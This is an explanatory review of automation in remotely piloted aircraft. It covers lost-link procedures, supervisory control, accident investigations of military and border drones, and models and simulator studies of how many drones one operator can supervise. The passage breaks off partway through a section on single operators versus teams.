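# Automation in remotely piloted aircraft: automatic takeoff, landing and routine missions with one operator for several drones

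## From flying an aircraft to supervising it: the parts, roles and terms

A drone, or uncrewed aircraft, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. It flies by remote command, by its own software, or by both. Drones vary widely in size. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs's survey of the human side of the subject, gives the examples of the 18-kilogram ScanEagle, which takes off from a catapult, and the 6,700-kilogram Global Hawk. Many early drones needed a person on the ground to steer them by hand for at least part of the flight. Software now does most of the steering and navigation, and often the takeoff and landing, and one person may look after several aircraft at once. How safe this is depends on what the person still has to do, and on how well someone who has mostly been watching can take over when something goes wrong.

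### The aircraft, the ground station and the link

The aircraft carries an autopilot, a computer that reads the instruments and moves the control surfaces or changes the speed of the rotors. The operator is the person who works at the control station on the ground, which may be a tablet or a cabin full of screens. Aviation law often uses "operator" for the firm or agency that runs the flights, but "operating organization" is a clearer name for that. One person, the pilot in command, is legally responsible for each flight, even if they never touch the controls. A data link connects the station to the aircraft. Its uplink carries commands to the aircraft, and its downlink returns the aircraft's position, its condition and usually a camera picture.

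The link is slow compared with a pilot's hands. According to Hobbs, a command sent through a nearby antenna takes around 100 milliseconds to reach the aircraft, most of it spent processing the signal at either end. The downlink adds about another 100 milliseconds. Through a satellite, the round trip can take a second or more, and the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, warns that the aircraft sometimes takes several seconds to respond.

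A hobbyist flying a model in a field watches the aircraft directly, so the only delay is in the uplink. An operator at a screen sees where the aircraft was a moment earlier, corrects for that, and sees the result a second later. The operator naturally corrects again, too strongly, and the aircraft begins to swing from side to side of the intended path. Even delays of less than a tenth of a second can spoil this sort of tracking. An aircraft that needed constant steering would also be lost the first time the link dropped out. For both reasons, Hobbs concludes that virtually all remotely piloted aircraft need some automation on board, and that their pilots become supervisors.

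Distance slows an operator's response and also removes the physical sensations that help a pilot notice problems. One operator told Hobbs and two colleagues about a throttle that stuck during a climb. A pilot on board would have felt that the aircraft was not leveling off, but the operator had only delayed digital readouts and did not notice until the aircraft was 300 feet above its intended altitude.

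The delay also matters to air traffic controllers. Writing for the controllers' international federation, Diotalevi (2026) says in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that remotely piloted aircraft might need wider spacing from other traffic, especially around airports. The final results of that work were still unpublished in April 2026.

### Three control loops in one flight

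A control loop repeatedly measures something, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes flying a drone as three such loops, one inside another.

Flying a drone on a pipeline patrol involves three control loops, along with monitoring the aircraft's health. The inner loop holds attitude and speed. If a gust lifts the left wing, this loop levels the wings at once and keeps the aircraft fast enough to stay in the air. The middle loop follows the patrol route, which is a list of waypoints (positions with an altitude attached). If a crosswind pushes the aircraft off the line between two waypoints, this loop turns the nose into the wind until the aircraft is back on the line. It also keeps the aircraft on schedule and out of forbidden airspace. The outer loop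 decides where to go and what to look at. If the camera shows a dark patch beside the pipe, somebody has to judge whether it is oil or shadow, whether to circle for another look, and whether there is enough fuel to do that and inspect the rest of the pipeline. The engine, fuel and link need monitoring throughout, but a busy operator checks them only now and then.

Each loop depends on the ones inside it. A drone can't inspect a pipe if it is off its route, and it can't follow the route if it has stalled. An operator who flies by hand therefore has to put the inner loop first and has little attention left for anything else. Cummings and colleagues blame many crashes of the Predator, a US military drone, on operators who failed to keep to these priorities.

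An autopilot that keeps the wings level leaves the operator to navigate, make decisions and monitor the aircraft's condition. Once software also follows the waypoints, the operator still has to choose them, interpret the picture and notice trouble. Neither kind of automation does the work of the next loop out, so an autopilot holding its altitude will fly into a hillside if the waypoints lead there. For a group of aircraft, Cummings and colleagues propose giving each aircraft its own automated inner and middle loops, while the operator runs one outer loop for the whole group. In 2007 they argued that automation could not in general supply the judgment the outer loop needs. Software has since taken over much of the routine observation in that loop.

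The tasks in the other loops stay where they were, but people may do them differently. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarize a series of simulator experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In one, participants divided new photography tasks among several drones and then changed the drones' routes to fit them. They finished both jobs faster when the two had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other mostly manual. A second experiment, with a heavier load, showed the same pattern, which the researchers attributed to mode errors, in which a person acts on a mistaken belief about what the automation is currently set to do. In an earlier test, high automation had slowed people down because they spent the time checking an imperfect route planner's suggestions.

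### What the aircraft does when the link fails

If the pipeline drone passes behind a ridge and loses its signal, it continues with the last command it received while an onboard timer runs. It doesn't turn for home immediately because some gaps last only a few milliseconds, and turning back at every one would keep it from finishing a patrol. The wait may be a few seconds near an airport and far longer over open country. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), the United Nations civil aviation agency's standard for command and control (C2) links, which applies from 26 November 2026, calls this interval the "lost C2 Link decision time". The link counts as interrupted until that time runs out, and as lost afterward.

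The aircraft then begins a procedure the crew stored beforehand. It may climb, since height often brings the antenna back into view, or fly to a set point and circle there. If the link does not return, the aircraft follows a return route at set altitudes to a landing place, where a drone with automatic landing equipment can land itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) lists the procedure's minimum contents as a route, points to orbit, altitudes, a way for people to communicate, and termination points, where an aircraft with no prospect of getting back deliberately ends its flight, for example by ditching. Many drones also switch their transponder, the radio that identifies an aircraft on controllers' screens, to code 7400, so that controllers know to look up the procedure and keep other traffic clear. Britain has also adopted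 the code, though ICAO had not recognized it when Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* reported the change.

Small drones go through a shorter version of this sequence. A drone made by Skydio continues an automated task while the timer runs, or stops and hovers if the operator was flying it by hand. It then returns as the operator configured before takeoff and lands by itself.

When the signal comes back, ICAO requires the pilot to act before the aircraft leaves the lost-link state. Care is needed at this point because, as Hobbs explains, a control that somebody moved during the outage could take effect suddenly.

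The stored lost-link plan can become unsafe during a flight, because a route home that was safe at takeoff may cross a mountain an hour later. Hobbs reports that operators therefore update the plan as often as every ten minutes. One operator he interviewed described a plan that would have flown the aircraft into terrain on the way to its next waypoint. The aircraft did not lose its link, and the next crew found the mistake when they took over.

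On 6 May 2017 the US Air Force lost an MQ-9, a large military drone. According to the *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*, one crew had flown the mission by satellite and then handed the aircraft to a second crew near the airfield for the landing. The second pilot tried to send a new emergency plan, and the display briefly showed that it was transmitting, but the plan never took effect. The crew also switched off the satellite modem, a common way of getting ahead on the checklist, which cut the first crew's link to the aircraft. On final approach, another MQ-9, parked on the ground and transmitting at high power, blocked the downlink. After about a minute without data, the crew shut down the uplink, as their emergency procedure required, so that the aircraft would fly its stored plan. The stored plan was still the first crew's, which led away from the airfield, with the downlink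 transmitters off, through more waypoints than the fuel would cover. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed two hours and thirteen minutes after the downlink failed.

### Supervisory control, consent and exception

Supervisory control means setting goals for an automated system, watching it, and stepping in when needed, instead of steering it continuously. Cummings and colleagues take the term from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The important word in the definition is "intermittently", because the operator interacts with the computer only now and then while it controls the aircraft continuously.

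An operator can supervise a second aircraft while the first needs no attention. In one-to-many operation, written 1:N, one person is responsible for N aircraft. In m:N operation, a team of m people shares N aircraft, so one of them can concentrate on an aircraft in trouble while the rest cover the others. Fan-out is the estimated number of vehicles that one person can handle. In 2007, the Predator and the smaller Shadow each still needed a crew of two.

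Software that can propose a route or a target needs a rule for when it may act. Under management by consent, it acts only after the operator approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator stops it, usually within a fixed time. Cummings and colleagues review experiments with mixed results. In one group of studies, with up to four drones, management by consent gave the best performance, awareness and trust. Other studies found that operators who had to approve everything did much worse as the workload rose, and that management by exception helped them with scheduling. The difference makes sense because each approval takes time, and an operator with several aircraft has little to spare.

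Management by exception can lead to automation bias, the habit of relying on a computer's answer without checking it. The US Army's Patriot missile batteries worked this way in the Iraq war, and their crews had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. The batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Management by exception was not the only cause, because the displays were confusing and often wrong and the crews lacked training. Operators can also fail to check the computer's proposals under management by consent. In one of the reviewed experiments, operators of simulated combat drones had to accept or reject each plan. They grew used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and under higher automation the drones attacked more objects that were not targets.

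### Awareness and workload

An operator needs situation awareness to judge a proposal, and researchers divide this awareness into three levels. An operator with ten drones perceives that one battery is at 30 percent (level 1), understands that this is too little to finish the task and fly home (level 2), and anticipates that the drone will soon turn back across the path of another (level 3). A screen full of readings can give the operator the first level without the other two.

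*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested awareness by questioning six professional pilots who inspected simulated buildings with up to 15 drones on a three-dimensional display. The pilots could keep track of five to ten drones. With more, they switched to reacting to alerts, a form of management by exception, although nobody had told them to. A simulator study of six people can't establish how many drones one pilot can track, but the change in how they worked is informative.

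Workload is the demand a task puts on a person. Overload is more demand than the person can keep up with, and underload is too little to hold their attention. The most common measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each on a separate scale.

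Such ratings record how hard the work felt, which may have little to do with how well it went. In *Impact of communication delays on pilot workload and performance in RPAS landings*, Rehder, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) had 18 Brazilian Air Force pilots land a simulated drone by hand with a two-second satellite delay. Each pilot flew through a series of rings three times, with a different display each time. The researchers compared the workload ratings with the average distance from the center of the rings. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.26 for the overall NASA-TLX score and 0.42 for simple ratings given during the flight, both of which are weak. All the measured flights had the delay, so the experiment cannot show how much harder the delay made the landing.

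Rehder and colleagues suggest adding body sensors, such as an electrocardiogram for the heartbeat and electrodes for the electrical activity of the skin. These can record throughout a flight without interrupting the operator. Performance must still be measured as well, because a calm operator may be coping well or may have missed the problem.

### Bainbridge's argument

Supervising several drones may be harder than it looks, for reasons that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out in 1983. *Ironies of Automation* is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from airliner cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take control when it fails. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the work and can make the hard parts harder.

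One problem is that physical skills fade without use. Skilled plant operators could move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while beginners made it swing around the target. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. Operators take over when something is wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process also fades, since people retrieve best what they use often.

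A supervisor also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but a supervisor who must step in at once has no time for this. Watching more closely does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms can monitor the process, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

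Her remedies were regular practice at hand control, either on the job or in a simulator, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. She gave an aircraft in flight as an example of something that cannot just stop. That is true of a large fixed-wing drone, but a small one with rotors can often hover or land where it is. This makes it more like a plant that can be shut down, so her argument should apply less to it. Her point about manual skill also changes where a drone offers little or no hand control. The Flight Safety Foundation tells remote pilots that stick-and-rudder flying is no longer their safety net, because everything they do goes through the system that flies the aircraft. These operators can instead lose their understanding of what that system is doing and why.

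If Bainbridge's argument holds for drones, operators who have been supervising should step in later and less accurately than operators who have been flying. This gap should widen as interventions become rarer and as each person takes on more aircraft, and shrink with practice and more time to think. Experiments and accident records can test these predictions. The argument would fail for drones if supervisors took over as well as pilots who were already flying by hand. It would lose most of its importance if software handled nearly every surprise, so that operators rarely had to take over.

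## Hand-flown and pre-programmed drones: designs and accidents, 1990s to 2006

The accident record of the 1990s and early 2000s is a first test of these predictions, because the US military flew some drones by hand and others almost entirely by software.

### From the runway's edge to the keyboard

The Army's Hunter, a twin-engine surveillance drone with a 29-foot wingspan, needed two pilots who took turns. An external pilot stood beside the runway, watched the aircraft and flew the takeoff with a handheld controller much like a hobbyist's. An internal pilot in the ground station then took over and set altitude, heading and airspeed with knobs, while the autopilot steered. The external pilot took control again for the landing and had to bring the aircraft down so that its hook caught a cable stretched across the runway. The Navy's smaller Pioneer worked much the same way, though at sea it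 landed by flying into a net on the ship.

When an external pilot moves the stick to the right, the aircraft goes to the pilot's right while flying away, but to the pilot's left while flying back to land. The pilot therefore has to reverse every correction just when the aircraft is low and there is little room for a mistake.

The Air Force's Predator, which first flew in 1994, put the pilot indoors with a stick, rudder pedals and a forward-looking camera. This eliminated the reversal, since the pilot always saw the world from the aircraft's nose, but the camera covered only 30 degrees. According to *Crash Course*, a NASA history of drone accidents (Merlin, 2013), a pilot circling to land in an ordinary cockpit keeps track of the runway through the side windows, but the remote pilot could not see it until the final turn. Until then, the remote pilot had to follow an icon on a map screen mounted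 well above the flight instruments.

Flying an aircraft by hand from the ground is hard work. In 1973, when the NASA test pilot Einar Enevoldson remotely flew an unpowered scale model of the F-15 fighter, his heart beat 130 to 140 times a minute. On a typical test flight with the pilot on board, the figure was 70 to 80.

The operators of the Global Hawk, which first flew in 1998, had no stick and no outside view. Software flew the whole mission from a stored plan, including taxiing, takeoff and landing, while the crew watched an icon on a map, worked the sensors and entered any commands by keyboard and mouse. Most of the effort came before the flight. Negotiations over targets and routes could begin 270 days before a mission, and writing and checking the plan took three to five weeks. *Innovative Development*, a history of the flight tests from the research institute RAND, quotes one operator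 as saying that the designers expected people to use the aircraft like a "wind-up toy". The Air Force squadron that helped with the tests wanted to do more with it, and its operators found workarounds to photograph targets that were not in the plan.

The Army's small Shadow fell between the hand-flown and pre-programmed designs. A launcher threw it into the air, an operator chose its altitude, heading and speed from computer menus, and an automatic system landed it. The crew had no camera picture during the landing, so somebody outside had to tell them the aircraft was down before they stopped the engine.

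### What the accident studies counted

*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorted the military's accident records by cause. Its "human factors" category covered errors by the flight crew as well as poor displays, alarms and procedures. An accident could have more than one cause.

| Aircraft | How it landed | Accidents with human factors | Crew landing errors among those |
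|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | External pilot | 15 of 32 (47%) | 7 of 15 |
| Pioneer | External pilot | 68 of 239 (28%) | 46 of 68 |
| Shadow | Automatic system | 5 of 24 (21%) | None listed |
| Predator | Pilot using nose camera | 8 of 12 (67%) | 1 of 8 |
| Global Hawk | Stored plan | 1 of 3 | None |

These percentages don't show which aircraft were safer, because they are shares of accidents rather than accidents per flight hour. A drone whose engine often fails can have a low share of accidents involving human factors even if its crews fly badly. Mechanical and electrical failures contributed to 156 of the Pioneer's 239 accidents. Williams links such failures to cheap construction, including wooden propellers and poor sealing against rain.

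The records also differed. The Army's database could include accidents with only a few thousand dollars of damage, while the Air Force released only its most serious class, which generally meant the loss of an aircraft or at least a million dollars of damage. The Air Force investigated those accidents in detail, but many Army and Navy entries were only a sentence or so long, because until shortly before the study neither service had classed its drones as aircraft. A thorough investigation is more likely to uncover a confusing display or a skipped step, which may partly explain why the share of accidents attributed to human factors is so high for the Predator. Williams also had to use personal judgment to sort the accidents, and thought the control stations were too different for pooling the data to make sense.

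Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues at the US Air Force pooled accidents from the military services in a study they finished in March 2005 and published in 2006. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) reports that they examined 221 accidents from 1994 to 2003 and found human factors in 133 of them, or 60 percent. Williams's figures add up to 97 of 310, or 31 percent, for many of the same aircraft and years. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. The Air Force team used a standard scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which also covers failures of supervision and organization, while Williams put mistakes by maintenance staff in a separate category. Earlier estimates had ranged from 17 to 51 percent, so a figure for "human error" in drone accidents means little unless the term is defined.

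### The Global Hawk taxi accident, 1999

On 6 December 1999 a Global Hawk landed safely at Edwards Air Force Base in California, stopped, and then drove itself off the runway.

Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, traces the problem to a rule about descents in the planning software. When two consecutive waypoints differed in altitude by more than a set amount, the software assigned a speed of 155 knots (almost 180 miles an hour) to the leg between them, which was right for an aircraft descending to land. The programmers had not considered that two waypoints on the ground might differ by that much. Two of the taxi waypoints did, so the software assigned the same speed to the taxi leg between them.

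Several people could have caught the number, but it was in a part of the plan that nobody expected to use. *Innovative Development* reports that the planners were preparing five or more missions at a time, with software that was not designed for long flights with hundreds of waypoints. They had not validated the taxi commands for this contingency. The test squadron said afterward that it had expected planning to break down somewhere.

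On the day of the accident, a temperature problem in the electronics bay led the crew to order an early return, which put the aircraft into its contingency mode. Heavy traffic at Edwards then forced it onto a secondary contingency plan, the one with the unchecked taxi commands. After the landing, the crew told the aircraft to taxi without knowing what taxi speed the plan specified. It accelerated, could not make a turn and ran into the desert, and its nose gear collapsed. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* puts the damage at $5.3 million and describes a mistaken command, while Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, attributes the accident to a software glitch. Both descriptions fit, since the software carried out a mistaken command as programmed.

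The program changed how it validated plans and flew no more tests until March 2000. A pilot controlling the throttle by hand would be unlikely to have taxied at 155 knots, but one wrong speed is easy to miss in a plan with hundreds of waypoints.

Another Global Hawk had already crashed in March 1999, when officials at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada tested the radio code that makes an aircraft end its flight. They didn't know that a Global Hawk was within range over a neighboring test area. The crash cost about $45 million. According to *Innovative Development*, nobody on board or on the ground could have disregarded the signal. Williams's count, which for the Air Force begins in December 1999, does not include this crash.

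The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, crashed in a similar way in November 2000. Ground handling had damaged its antennas, and its altimeter read two feet while it hovered at 500 feet. When the crew commanded a landing, it descended two feet, registered a touchdown and shut down its engine.

### The Predator B crash near Nogales, 2006

The Predator B, which the Air Force calls the MQ-9, is a larger, turboprop-powered relative of the Predator. In 2006 US Customs and Border Protection was using one to watch the Mexican border at night, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots. On 25 April it crashed near Nogales, Arizona. This was the first uncrewed aircraft accident that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, according to AINonline's *NTSB* (2007).

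The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a ground station with two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a Border Patrol agent who operated the camera. Each console had a condition lever, whose function depended on whether the console was controlling the aircraft or the camera. On the pilot's console, the forward position let fuel reach the engine, the middle position cut the fuel off, and the rear position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the air. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and was usually left in the middle, which locked the setting. Switching flight control to the camera console would therefore stop the engine unless someone first moved that lever forward.

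Soon after the pilot began a shift at 3 a.m., one of his screens went blank and came back frozen. He asked the agent in the other seat to move so he could switch consoles. The checklist required a pilot at each console and matching lever positions before the switch. The pilot, who was alone at the controls and said he was in a hurry, did not use the checklist.

According to the computer log, control passed to the second console at 3:32:57. One second later, the lever was in the stop position, and at 3:33:01 an engine-out warning appeared on the display. An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician on duty took it for the loss of a satellite connection. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. At some point he telephoned an instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp.

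The pilot and the technician decided to cut the radio link so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, climb to 15,000 feet and follow its stored route. With its engine stopped, it could only glide, and it soon sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna. To save its battery, it had also switched off some equipment, including the backup satellite link, which the automatic engine restart needed. Nobody was hurt, though the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* records that the wreck lay within 100 yards of a house.

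Cutting the link can be the right response when a workstation freezes. The workstations also froze in a later Global Hawk loss, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*, and that aircraft could have landed by itself if the pilot had cut the link promptly. The right action depended on the state of the aircraft, which the pilot at Nogales had misread.

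The pilot had 3,571 hours of flying experience, including 519 on the original Predator but only 27 on the Predator B. The original Predator had no equivalent of the Predator B's condition lever. His training records showed no practice in switching consoles, and he had not completed the modules on handovers. Customs and Border Protection had let him fly only if an instructor was in the station. The consoles had frozen 16 times since the previous December, and twice shortly before this flight took off.

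The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the missing instructor as the probable cause, and listed the unresolved freezes, poor maintenance procedures and weak oversight as contributing factors. Its 22 recommendations included a design that prevented accidental engine shutdowns, warnings that distinguished urgent faults from minor ones, and a backup pilot within reach.

The same hazard had appeared in July 2004, when a console failed during a test of the Altair, a derivative of the Predator B, and the engine stopped as the second console took control. Observers blamed a fuel switch in the wrong position. The pilot used the checklist and had enough height to restart the engine. Williams had described the event in print by December 2004, sixteen months before the Nogales accident.

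### Where the errors went

Handovers went wrong on aircraft as different as the Hunter and the Predator. A maintenance worker left a Hunter's autopilot switched off, and the external pilot, who flew by hand, had no reason to notice. The internal pilot took over expecting the autopilot to hold the altitude and noticed the descent too late. In January 2002, a Predator crew did the handover steps in the wrong order and switched off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable.

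The Army lost the use of two Shadows in one mission. The automatic landing system failed on one aircraft, and the crew sent it a command to stop its engine. The aircraft's antenna was broken, so it never acknowledged the command, which stayed in the ground station's software. When the same station took control of a second Shadow on its approach, that aircraft received the command and crashed too.

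Williams concluded that the crew receiving an aircraft often did not know how its systems were set, because they had skipped a checklist or the display did not show the settings. One proposed remedy was to connect the two stations so that all the settings would have to match during a transfer, which would have prevented the fuel cutoff at Nogales.

Cases like these suggest that automation removed handling errors and moved some of the remaining errors into planning, interfaces and handovers. The evidence on handling is strongest where automation replaced an external pilot. Crew landing errors played a part in 53 of the 83 human-factors accidents on the Hunter and Pioneer, while the Shadow had no such errors. But the Shadow's automatic landing system failed in 6 of its 24 accidents (25 percent), a similar share to the 7 of the Hunter's 32 (22 percent) that involved landing errors by external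 pilots. Comparing the safety of automatic and manual landings would require the number of landings of each kind. Automatic landing systems later improved enough to be used on large drones such as the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper and the British Army's Watchkeeper.

The Predator's accident record makes it harder to attribute interface and handover errors to automation. Its pilots flew by hand, yet six of its eight human-factors accidents involved procedures and only one involved a landing error. One pilot accidentally erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight. The key sequence that controlled the lights was almost the same as the one that stopped the engine. In August 2006, another pilot tried to raise the landing gear but pressed the switch that shut off the engine, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*. Such errors come from controlling an aircraft through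 a computer on the ground, and flying by hand does not prevent them. Planning errors depend more directly on automation, since only a pre-programmed aircraft will carry out a plan whose flaws its crew has not noticed. However, the evidence for planning errors comes mostly from one accident in a sample of three.

### The case for hand flying

Engineers who kept a pilot at the controls argued that nobody can program an aircraft for events nobody has foreseen. The X-36, a small tailless jet that NASA and Boeing tested in the 1990s, had a high risk of surprises because of its unusual shape. The program gave it a pilot on the ground with a full-size stick, pedals and throttle, and avoided the cost of an autonomous system that might react badly to something new. According to Merlin, the Boeing test pilot Laurence Walker argued in 1997 against shrinking the cockpit to suit the small aircraft. A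 remote pilot already lacks peripheral vision and the feeling of motion, so Walker wanted more cues in the station, including sound.

The loss of NASA's Helios in June 2003 seemed to support this view. The light, high-altitude aircraft broke apart after meeting turbulence it could not withstand. Its pilot could give only autopilot-style commands, and the accident report criticized the lack of direct attitude control and of instruments designed to show that the aircraft was about to go out of control. Direct control would not necessarily have saved Helios, however, and shortly before the breakup the pilot was already overloaded, partly by preparations for a handover.

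Hand flying also keeps a crew in practice. Williams acknowledged Bainbridge's point that people who work with automation become worse at noticing its errors and taking over. Williams suggested either keeping pilots better informed of what the aircraft was about to do and able to intervene, or making automation flexible enough to cope with events its designers had not anticipated. Flexible automation of this kind was still a young field in 2006.

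On the Predator, mixing hand flying and automation could be worse than using either alone. The stick had no effect while the autopilot was on, the pilot's main display did not show whether the autopilot was on, and turning it off took about seven seconds and four menus. In November 2004 a pilot lining up to land saw that the aircraft would come down short of the runway. He pulled back on the stick, but he had left the autopilot's airspeed hold engaged, and the nose did not rise. The aircraft kept its programmed speed and hit the ground 300 feet short of the runway.

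The Air Force study found that experienced military pilots made as many errors of judgment as enlisted operators with no earlier flight training. It also cited laboratory work in which 150 to 200 hours of flying were enough for most pilots to learn the Predator's basic maneuvers and landings, and in which veterans did not significantly outperform less experienced pilots on simple simulated tasks. Some veterans may have had to unlearn their reliance on balance and peripheral vision. A NASA review cited in the study found that playing the aircraft's noise in the ground station may have saved some drones, which suggests that remote pilots lacked some information that a supervisor could use just as well.

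## How many aircraft can one person supervise? Models, simulator studies and an Air Force trial

When a drone follows its route automatically, its operator has spare time, which researchers and air forces have long hoped to use for supervising more drones. The number of drones one person can supervise depends on how often each one needs help, how long that help takes, and what happens to the others in the meantime.

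### The fan-out equation

The usual equation for estimating fan-out comes from work on robots. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024), a review of 35 experiments with one person and several robots, credits it to Olsen and Wood (2004) and Crandall and colleagues (2005). The equation uses two measurements: neglect time (NT), which is how long a vehicle can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator then takes to bring its performance back up.

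Suppose a drone photographs a field by itself for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of the operator's attention before it can start on the next field. One full cycle lasts 11 minutes, and the operator is busy for 1 of them. The other 10 minutes leave room for ten more drones at a minute each, so the operator can handle 11. In general, fan-out (FO) is the length of the cycle divided by the part of it that the operator spends on one vehicle:

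FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The result depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. If it is acceptable for a drone to circle for five minutes after finishing a field, the neglect time rises to 15 minutes and the fan-out to 16, although neither the drone nor the operator has improved.

An operator could also handle eleven drones only if they needed help strictly in turn and the operator never paused. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. Each drone in the example takes up one-eleventh of the operator's time, so the operator would stay just below that level with seven drones and exceed it with eight.

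### Adding the time aircraft spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell extended the equation because a drone that needs help rarely gets it at once. The operator may be busy with another drone, so that a queue forms, or may not have noticed the problem at all. Even when the operator turns to the right drone, it has to wait while the person works out what is wrong and what to do. The interaction time already includes this thinking, so only the queues and the unnoticed problems go into the new term, waiting time (WT):

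WT = time in queues + time unnoticed

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 1.5 minutes per cycle, fan-out becomes 10 / (1 + 1.5) + 1, which is 5. The estimate drops by more than half, even though the drones fly as well as before and the operator deals with each request just as quickly.

Cummings and Mitchell put waiting time in the denominator as a penalty, because a drone performs badly the whole time it waits and the operator should have been dealing with it. A strict count of the operator's time would leave waiting out, since a drone in a queue takes up none of the operator's attention. Long waits would then even raise the number of drones per person, because each drone would come back for help less often.

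The estimate is partly circular because waiting time also depends on the number of drones. A drone in a fleet of five will usually wait less for the operator than one in a fleet of eleven, so waits measured at one fleet size are a poor guide to waits at another. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

They measured the waits in a simulator with 12 people, who each supervised four drones on a mission against air defenses. The drones followed planned routes, and the participants changed the plans when targets or threats changed. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a new plan and one with 13. The participants worked with one of four scheduling aids:

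- a table of times
- the same information as a graphical timeline
- a timeline with software that warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes
- a timeline with management by exception, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds

Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for working out and sending a solution and 35 seconds in queues. In a typical case, a drone kept circling because the participant had forgotten to fire at its target. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busy session into the equation, estimated capacity fell by 36 percent under management by exception and by as much as 67 percent with the other aids.

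The software that suggested changes worked unexpectedly badly in the busy session. Participants kept rearranging the schedule to remove busy periods that had not yet arrived, and lost track of what the drones were doing. Following a suggestion removed one conflict but sometimes created another. Only three people used each aid, so much of the difference between the aids may be due to differences between the people. The finding about unnoticed problems is based on all 12 participants and held in both sessions.

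### From one aircraft to fifteen

Even a second aircraft is a considerable burden if the operator has to do much of the flying. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one drone and with two, while searching for targets and watching for system faults. Some pilots had an autopilot, some had audible fault alerts, and some had neither. Both aids improved performance. The autopilot also helped with the target search, which suggests that steering had drawn attention away from the camera image.

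Those aids were reliable. An imperfect one can take more time than it saves, as Ruff and Calhoun's participants found when they had to check a route planner's suggestions. The operator's authority over the software also affects performance. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) varied the quality of a decision aid and the level of automation in a simulated search for targets. Participants performed clearly better under management by consent than under management by exception or manual control.

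Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, compared earlier studies and found that operators handled four or five vehicles under management by consent, and eight to twelve only under management by exception. The studies used different tasks and measures, so these ranges are only a rough guide.

Porat and colleagues ran a series of studies with experienced military operators in a simulated control room. They first asked how many drones one person could watch for technical faults, without running the missions. Five reservists each began with five drones, a screen that displayed one drone's readings at a time, and a paper checklist of normal values. Checking a single drone took five minutes. The operators found most faults late, needed about 13 minutes to trace a cause, and took three minutes to notice a drone straying from its route. They were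 exhausted within the hour and could not imagine adding a sixth drone.

The researchers then improved the display in steps. They marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault and put all the drones on one screen. The operators then noticed most faults within about five seconds, and supervising ten drones was no harder than supervising five. A later version showed a single status icon for each drone on the map and alerted the operator when a drone left its route, which cut the time to notice a deviation from three minutes to five seconds. With that display, the operators managed 15 to 17 drones.

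The researchers also added graphs of how each reading had changed over time. Operators could then trace nearly all faults in less than five minutes, but they could supervise only about ten drones because they spent more time on each diagnosis. In terms of the equation, the alerts had shortened the waiting time, while the graphs encouraged longer interactions. Judging the graphs only by the number of drones would miss the fact that operators understood the faults better.

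In a test of simulated missions, seven drone operators and three users of other military cameras tracked a vehicle through a city. They kept the camera locked on the vehicle 31 percent of the time with one drone and 42 percent with two that flew as a pair, the second positioning itself relative to the first. Many used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close one. The operators then used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and search a shoreline. Seven of the ten gave up before the end, although each scenario lasted only four minutes.

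### One operator or a team

Porat and colleagues next compared single operators with teams that had the same number of drones. Both had to watch a building, report every vehicle that entered or left, and follow suspicious ones. In some runs, the single operators had extra aids that the teams never had, such as a command that made the camera automatically revisit a list of points.

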